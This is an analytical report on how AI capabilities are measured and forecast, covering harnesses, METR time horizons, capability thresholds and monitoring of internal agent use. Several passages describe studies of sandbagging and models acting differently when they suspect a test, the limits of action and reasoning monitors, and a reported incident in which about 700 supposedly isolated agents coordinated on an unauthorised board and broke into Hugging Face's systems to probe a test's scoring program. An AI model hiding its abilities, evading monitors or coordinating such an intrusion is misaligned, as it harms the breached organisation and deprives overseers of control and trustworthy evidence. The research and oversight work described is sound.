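OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the problem in July. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game afresh on each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those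 games. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this finding, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support it.

A harness can also add ability that the model lacks. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), weaker models did much better with harnesses built by strong models, partly because the builder had already worked out how to solve some of the problems. Those scores therefore partly reflect the builder's ability. The Provider Adapter seems different, since it gives Astra back its own earlier reasoning and no hints about the games. The human testers could also remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so 99.9% is the more informative score for what Astra can do. ARC Prize also tried a harness that let Astra write and run code, but those results are harder to compare with the human testers' results because the testers had no such tool.

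With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among members of the public who completed it, so this result is superhuman compared with an ordinary successful player, but nobody has shown that Astra would beat the best players.

Comparing scores across harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

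### Whether tests can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests cannot establish an upper bound on a model's abilities. A success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure is not strong evidence that it lacks one, because testers have no principled way to know when they have elicited everything. The same model might succeed later with a new harness or a little more training. In an early test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a type of software flaw. With a better harness from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them over several. An older public model also turned out to be able to reproduce an Erdős result. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model may learn a missing skill from the material it sees during a task,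 so even failing at every part of a task does not rule out success at the whole.

They make a partial exception for misuse. Testers only need to be better than potential attackers at eliciting dangerous abilities, because attackers can't use abilities they can't elicit. Testers lose this advantage if attackers can obtain the model itself and adapt it just as freely. The exception also doesn't cover an AI system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester managed to elicit.

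The argument is convincing against the claim that tests can establish an absolute upper bound, but many decisions need only a limit under stated conditions, such as a particular harness, 10 million tokens and ten attempts, which tests can estimate. The 60-hour upper bound on Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is one such limit. It allows for statistical error in METR's measurements but not for a better harness, and Starace notes that METR regards its published time horizons as lower bounds.

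A failure is more informative when the model had a large elicitation budget. If the score stops rising while the budget grows tenfold, the model may be close to its limit. But a score can also level off in one long run when the model could do better across several runs. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens, and letting a single run continue to 10 million tokens gained almost nothing. When McFadyen and colleagues instead divided the 10 million tokens among ten separate runs and counted the best answer, the share of tasks with a good answer rose from 50% to 78%.

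Developers can also leave a safety margin, as their frameworks do when they call for safeguards before a model reaches a dangerous level. The margin has to be larger than the gap between measured and real ability, but nobody knows the size of that gap in advance. A margin of 30 points would have covered Starace's largest gap but not GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71%.

Training a model directly on the task, where possible, is the strongest way to check whether its score understates its ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, using models that some of the team had trained to hide part of their ability. Training on one correct worked example restored full performance in all of these models, although abilities hidden in this artificial way may be unusually easy to recover.

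Barnett and Thiergart object that people cannot write training examples of something no human can do. This is a serious problem, but the objection is slightly overstated because reinforcement learning needs only a check on the model's own attempts. It could train a model to factor numbers or write machine-checked proofs without any human solutions, although the model must sometimes succeed for there to be anything to reward. Training is therefore least helpful for tasks such as choosing drug targets, where people may have neither good examples nor a quick check.

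### Test awareness and deliberate underperformance

A model might also score differently because it recognises a test, or it might underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Li and colleagues asked 12 models whether conversations came from tests or real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76–89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and newer models from each of the three big companies did better than older ones. However, models may not consider whether they are being tested unless asked. In simulated robot tasks with hazards, *SayDo* (2026) found signs of suspicion in the visible reasoning of 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of longer ones.

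The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed, and much of it concerns safety rather than ability. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the other episodes. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing such suspicions from models' reasoning had little effect on their answers. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

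Detection of deliberate underperformance has worked poorly so far. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, one team prepared five models and another tried to identify which were holding back. The second team classified only one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three that were performing honestly. When it could also train the models, it got two out of five right, while tossing a coin would average two and a half. Five models and one team of testers are too few for a reliable detection rate, and because the researchers built in the underperformance, the result does not show that public models do the same. Training also improved some of the honest models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. That matters less to someone who only wants to know what a model can do, since the training brought out the hidden ability whether or not the testers could explain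 why it had been missing.

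## Early warning from trends, precursor tasks and thresholds

Even the best testing of a model shows only what that model can do, and the next one may do far more. To get advance notice, people can extrapolate trends from past models or watch for success on precursor tasks, which are easier tasks that a model should master before the one of concern. Developers can also set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they say they will add safeguards or restrict a model.

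### How METR computes a time horizon

The best-known trend is in METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and its main figure is the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. For some tasks METR has no reliable times, so it uses experts' estimates.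 METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the tasks in the original collection took people from one second to 16 hours.

METR then runs each model six times on every task. Software marks the results, and human reviewers check any run that looks like cheating. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve uses the logarithm of human time, so the step from one hour to two counts as much as the step from ten to twenty. The curve can be written as:

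p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and b sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. p is 80% when (t/h)^b equals 1/4.

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, nearly eleven times shorter. Because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, it also predicts 20% success on tasks of about 52 hours, nearly eleven times longer than the 50% horizon. The model's predicted success therefore declines gradually over a wide range of task lengths, with the 50% horizon in the middle.

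A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of tasks of about two hours, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would often be much faster.

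In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliability, which he considers the main problem with these systems. His objection is a good reason not to give a model two-hour jobs unsupervised. For early warning, though, 50% is arguably a late signal, since even one success in ten can be useful when the results are easy to check.

### Doubling times

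METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and fits an exponential trend, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The doubling time depends on which models and tasks the fit includes. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and compared the doubling times. The latest model in the new fit was Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
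|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (range 162–223) | 197 days, using old estimates for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The trend has steepened, but the measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Switching to the new collection of tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, largely because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. In March METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. A doubling time of about four months is therefore a reasonable summary of recent years, but the data are not precise enough to support a forecast that depends on the difference between three months and five.

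If a horizon starts at h and doubles every d months, it reaches h × 2^(m/d) after m months. With a four-month doubling time, a horizon grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between half-yearly tests. Going from 12 hours to 40 takes 1.74 doublings, or about seven months. With the doubling time since 2019, it would take eleven months.

Events have roughly matched the faster estimate. Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, came out in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models including Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. This only loosely confirms the faster estimate, because METR changed its tasks in between and the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain.

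### Why long horizons are hard to read

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its January task collection. The best models had nearly saturated it, leaving too few failures to show the task length at which their success rate drops to half. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. With so few long tasks, a few lucky runs can move the estimate by many hours.

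Longer tasks are expensive to add because each one requires paying several professionals for a week or more of work. Each must also be a single, connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

The human times are a weakness even for shorter tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in those times. An error as large as the typical difference between people, applied to every task, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the trend line up or down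 without changing its slope. With a four-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 changes the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months. The slope could be wrong if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

This reanalysis partly addresses Witkin's complaint in *Against the METR graph* that METR's human sample is very small and biased. It does not address his other complaint, that the tasks are unrealistic. METR acknowledges that software can score all of them, none involves dealing with other people or AI agents, and few penalise mistakes. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields but with very different horizons, so AI could have a week-long horizon in software and a horizon of minutes in another field.

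The November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tried to cover more of that ground. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These grades suggest progress, but nobody can fit a doubling time to them, and one of the researchers, Matt Putz, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

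### When success looks sudden

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that AI agents often have the skills for single steps and struggle to string them together. Simple multiplication shows why an ability can then seem to appear from nowhere. If a task has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing the whole task is p^n. If the attempt ends at the first mistake, the average number of steps completed is p + p² + … + p^n. For 50 steps:

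| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of finishing the task | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 9 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 18 |
| 98% | 36.4% | 31 |
| 99% | 60.5% | 39 |

A model whose success rate per step rises from 90% to 95% will still fail nearly every attempt at a long task, so a tester who records only finished tasks will see little change. Giving partial credit for completed steps shows the improvement, because the average number completed doubles. Real tasks are messier, since an agent may notice and repair a mistake, or one very hard step may stop every attempt at the same place.

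The same issue was behind a dispute over "emergent abilities". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues used the term for abilities found in larger models but not smaller ones, which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. If abilities generally appear this way, trends give little warning.

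Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the sudden jumps in ability came from the scoring. Under exact-match scoring, a model gets no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they gave credit for how close an answer was, the same models' scores rose smoothly with model size. They also made sudden jumps appear in image models by choosing a harsher score.

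Their argument shows that someone with the right measurements could often have seen progress coming, but the jumps can still do harm. A person who needs a correct sum, or fears a completed cyberattack, cares about success on the whole task, which can still rise quickly. Later work also suggests that scoring only partly explains the jumps. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), still found thresholds on some tasks when they used smoother scores. On those tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain point.

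In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller size than usual. They used this to predict when the ability would appear in larger models without that training. In the best cases, they could predict it for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. At recent rates of investment, this gives little warning, but more than an ordinary test would have.

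### A simulated network attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a cyber range, a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Its results illustrate both partial credit and its limits. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), AISI reported that the average number of steps completed within 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. With a larger token budget, Opus averaged 16 steps but never completed the attack. Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

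Counting only completed attacks would have given zero for every model until April, then 30%. The step counts showed well over a year earlier that models were getting closer, although not when one would complete an attack. If Opus had been equally likely to succeed at every step, an average of 16 steps would imply a success rate of about 95% per step and a completed attack in about one run in five. It completed none, so some steps were probably much harder than others. A forecast based only on the average would therefore have been somewhat too early, which for cyberattacks is better than too late.

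The range had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could take over a well-protected network. Still, it fits a broader pattern, as AISI was reporting by May 2026 that the newest models could complete longer cyber tasks than its earlier trend implied.

Partial credit is also possible for tasks without natural steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve equal improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Given up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. All four might have failed a test that required them to beat the human researchers outright.

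### Capability thresholds and margins

A warning is more useful if people have decided beforehand how to respond. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published frameworks that tie levels of dangerous ability to safeguards, and they revise them often. The table shows how they have set their levels and margins.

| Developer | Levels | How it leaves a margin |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" requires safeguards before release; "Critical" also requires them during development | Treats a model as having reached a level when it cannot rule this out |
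| Anthropic | Thresholds for particular abilities, each linked to stronger safeguards | Its 2023 policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, with a sixfold safety buffer |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Levels" in areas such as cybersecurity | Sets lower "alert thresholds", meant to go off before a model reaches the level itself |

Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, which it has since rewritten, a model that just avoids triggering a warning has one-sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous model. Its effective compute can grow at most fourfold before the next test, so it would still be below the dangerous level. This calculation assumes that researchers can translate a level of ability into an amount of effective compute, and that tests elicit everything the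 model can do.

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds account more directly for the time between tests. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for one cyber capability level but had not reached the level itself, and that a revised model might reach it within months.

The same reasoning works with time horizons. Suppose a developer wants to act before a model reaches a 40-hour horizon and tests every six months. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows about 2.8-fold between tests, so the alarm threshold has to be about 14 hours (40 ÷ 2.8). If the measured horizon could also be 2.3 times too low, as in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the threshold drops to about 6 hours. A developer who finds this too cautious could test monthly, which would reduce growth between tests to about 19%.

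OpenAI's experience in cybersecurity shows how little time can pass between one warning threshold and the next. Under its 2025 framework, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, and named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, about seven months later. The first decision was a precaution, so its models may have actually reached the two levels even closer together. A company that reviewed its safeguards once a year could have missed the High stage. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's later finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is also its first publicly released model to reach High in AI self-improvement.

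Outsiders often cannot check whether a model has crossed a threshold. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it collected evidence on AI research ability but did not try to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. The wording of a threshold can also leave room for disagreement. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in AI research has probably been crossed. She based this on a METR report that lacked most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic had redacted it (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

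### How forecasts have fared

Forecasters have often underestimated progress on benchmarks. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI scores a year ahead. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but the best model scored 50.3%. However, the forecasters slightly overestimated how well image models would resist deliberately misleading pictures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with strong track records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

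Forecasts of time horizons have erred in both directions. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote in early 2026 that a horizon of only 24 hours by the end of the year was no longer very plausible, and guessed that it would exceed 100 hours. The horizon reported in November, a work week, lies between those two figures. *METR time horizons now 10x year* expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months is slightly longer than the 89 days measured in January, but the tasks were different, so this is hardly evidence of a slowdown.

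*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted faster progress on this measure than has occurred. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, in the scenario's fast-takeoff version, models would by now complete software tasks that take people months. He argues that the gap is even larger for real work. Using data from inside the companies, he estimates 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's trend would give a figure for OpenAI 33 times higher.

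Part of that gap comes from how people measure the tasks. Naam grants that an expert who knows the work may be up to ten times faster than METR's newcomers, which would leave a gap of about three times. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible or vague requests, which cap the score as errors in an answer key do. Naam adjusts for this, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain. He has better support for his claim that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to how much of a researcher's job a model can do.

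OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the company's agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

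At least one prominent forecast of AI's effect on research was too low. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, but METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, mostly because of AI (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, and several other forecasters then brought their predictions forward, as thezvi describes in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. He complains that they should have done so months earlier, based on what the laboratories had already said. But the acceleration was much easier to see with the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, which outside forecasters did not have.

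## Monitoring models in use

Tests and forecasts are limited to what somebody decided in advance to look for. Once a model is in use, people give it tasks that no tester thought of, and records of that work can reveal abilities that no benchmark covers. Laboratories also use their own models to build new ones, so their records may show how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show this, and that showing it requires direct evidence from inside the companies. The argument is sound, but it means the public must depend on the companies for most of the evidence.

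### Task logs

The log of an AI agent's session typically contains the user's requests, the agent's replies, the commands it ran and their results. Companies collect far more logs than people could read, so they use models to sort them. In a study of coding sessions, Anthropic had a model read each transcript and classify it as one of nine kinds of work. The company then compared these labels with data its software records automatically, such as whether the session added any code. About 56% of sessions were for writing, fixing, testing or orchestrating code, and 14% were for planning or exploring. The automatic data can reveal that a session was wrongly labelled, but not whether the code was any good.

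Logs show what a model did more clearly than whether it succeeded. OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether its researchers' requests had succeeded and estimate how long each would have taken a person. It left out requests whose outcome was uncertain. Excluding them is sensible for a success rate, but it probably removes many of the tasks whose results are hardest to check, where a superhuman ability would be easiest to miss.

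Users also change what they ask for as models improve. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and four-fifths of its tasks are easy. Its overall success rate is 78%. A better model succeeds at 95% and 45%, but its users trust it more and give it as many hard tasks as easy ones, so its overall rate is only 70%. OpenAI avoids much of this problem by reporting success separately for tasks of different lengths. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions and found that the coding tool Claude Code was working on its own for longer. This may be because the model became more capable, or because people became more willing to leave it alone.

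Logs can also reveal actions that nobody asked for. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and another system analyses the activity afterwards. That month, the first monitor blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. The second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, which passes about 50 to people. A person therefore sees about one flagged transcript in 2,000, and the rest depend on the automated review being right.

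These monitors look for harmful behaviour. An agent that harmlessly solved a problem well beyond its known ability would probably go unnoticed unless the user recognised what it had done. To catch such cases, a company would also have to search its logs for surprising successes, such as completed tasks that were much longer than usual for the model.

### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed an attack, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July, a week after it had ended. OpenAI then shut down the service that ran its training environments, and later restored it with more restrictions.

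METR later reconstructed much of what had happened, in an investigation listed under 26 August in its *Featured Research*. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

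Testing one agent at a time would miss coordination on this scale. Without a comparison with human teams, the coordination does not count as superhuman, but it was clearly more than OpenAI had planned for. The agents left plenty of evidence, but nobody recognised it in time. A monitor that reads each transcript separately can easily miss a joint effort, because one agent's message to a shared board may look harmless on its own. Anthropic says it designed its monitoring partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. That is the right aim, but the figures for blocked actions and flagged transcripts do not show how often the monitoring achieves it.

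A company can estimate how much its monitor misses by planting behaviour for it to detect. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which agents worked on one of METR's software tasks and another model reviewed their actions, flagging any agent that seemed to be pursuing a different task as well. Detection accuracy depended on how strong the monitor was relative to the agent. This is a particular problem for superhuman models, because a laboratory may have no stronger model to monitor its strongest one.

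### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act, and a monitor can read this as well as the actions. The reasoning may show how a model reached a result, such as whether it worked out a proof itself or adapted one from an old paper, which is hard to tell from the proof alone. It can also reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. METR ran its monitoring experiment with and without access to the agents' reasoning to measure how much that access helps.

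Written reasoning is still only partial evidence of how a model produced its answer. A model may omit a step that mattered or include one that made no difference, as in the experiment where adding or removing written suspicions of being tested barely changed the answers. If the reasoning mentions a shortcut, that is good evidence that the model knew of it, but the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that the model didn't use one. A developer who penalises suspicious reasoning during training can make this worse, because the model may learn to write less of it without changing what it does.

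OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is a less reliable source of evidence than that of earlier models. This is worrying because people need more help understanding a model's work as it moves beyond their own ability. If the reasoning also becomes less informative, monitors have to rely more on actions and results, which often show a problem only after it has begun. Outsiders have even less evidence, since companies often keep the full reasoning private.

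### AI's share of AI research

Anthropic created its R&D Automation Index to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

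Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached AL5. The paper presents these figures as a way for the public to follow progress, but Anthropic did the measuring itself and used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. The figures could therefore rise if those models overrated Claude's role, or if staff began to write more about what Claude was doing.

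Even if every rating is right, the jump to 26% may exaggerate the change in ability. Work counts as led by Claude only if it is rated AL4 or higher. If much of the work was near the top of AL3 in February, a modest improvement could have moved it to AL4 within a few months. Tests that give no partial credit can make gradual improvement look sudden in the same way.

The index also doesn't measure speed. If AI takes over a share f of the working time and does that part instantly, while everything else takes as long as before, research becomes faster by a factor of:

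1 / (1 − f)

With f at 26%, the factor is about 1.35, and a doubling would require f to be 50%. The real factor could be higher, because Claude also helps with work it does not lead, or lower, because people still have to supervise. OpenAI similarly says of its own research that as automation progresses, the hardest tasks to automate take up more of the researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

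OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim also rests on the company's own measurements. In the previous six months, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully had involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI later put the success rate on such tasks at 35%, so if the same share still needed help, agents completed fewer than 18% of them unaided.

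By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends all night on a useless experiment adds to the total. The company's less formal evidence is arguably more persuasive. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped its sessions to concentrate on other system improvements. Researchers were also posting fewer requests in one of the main channels for technical help. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up those requests, so agents are probably solving problems that researchers used to take to colleagues.

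### Whether research has sped up

Anthropic has a separate test for a sustained doubling in the speed of its research. It had not met that test in September 2026, when it published the 26% figure. Its August risk report said AI had made AI research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 in September estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, as thezvi notes.

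METR's outside estimate, published in November, was that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That is close enough to two to leave open whether the rate has doubled. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, after allowing for other kinds of uncertainty, METR thought the true acceleration could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

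METR's comparison with the past also differs from a comparison with how fast research would be now without AI. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, although it considers this number very uncertain. If the earlier rate is 1 and the current rate is 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the rate without that extra help would be about 1.18. Research could therefore be almost twice as fast as it used to be, but only 1.6 times as fast as it would be without the extra help from AI (1.9 divided by 1.18). The full effect of AI would be somewhat larger, since researchers were already using it before October 2025.

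The benchmark index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much more useful the models have become for research. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But the estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

Employees' own estimates are much higher and much less reliable. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026)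 had already objected to Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey when it reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report. It criticised the survey's sample size and how the questions were framed, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about risk.

### What outsiders cannot see

Laboratories can use a model for months before the public sees it. METR's data on Anthropic included three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. thezvi argues that the internal models rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos with otherwise steady progress, a pattern that the public models alone would have allowed. Internal models also produced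 the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results in mathematics.

A delay of this kind makes public estimates of ability too low even when the tests are perfect. If time horizons double every four months and the public sees models three months late, the best internal model's horizon is about 1.7 times (2^(3/4)) that of the best public model. The public may also get less information than the company's reviewers. METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

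Anthropic has proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders from several organisations who would work inside the company with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the Automation Index. A company should find it harder to choose what embedded evaluators see than what occasional auditors see, and the evaluators could notice a new ability before anyone writes a report about it. But the company would still have to let them publish what they find.

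Another approach is to require companies to report. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies, and argues for more systematic collection. OpenAI believes that it and other companies should have to track publicly how close they are to AI that can improve itself. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also called for mandatory safety rules.

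Reports would need to cover a whole laboratory, because figures for one model can mislead. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra after signs that it might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Over the following week, the processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The other models started with a much larger allocation, so their increase offset about 85% of the fall. Someone who saw only the figures for Astra would have thought that training had slowed sharply, when most of the computing power taken from Astra-class models had moved to other models.

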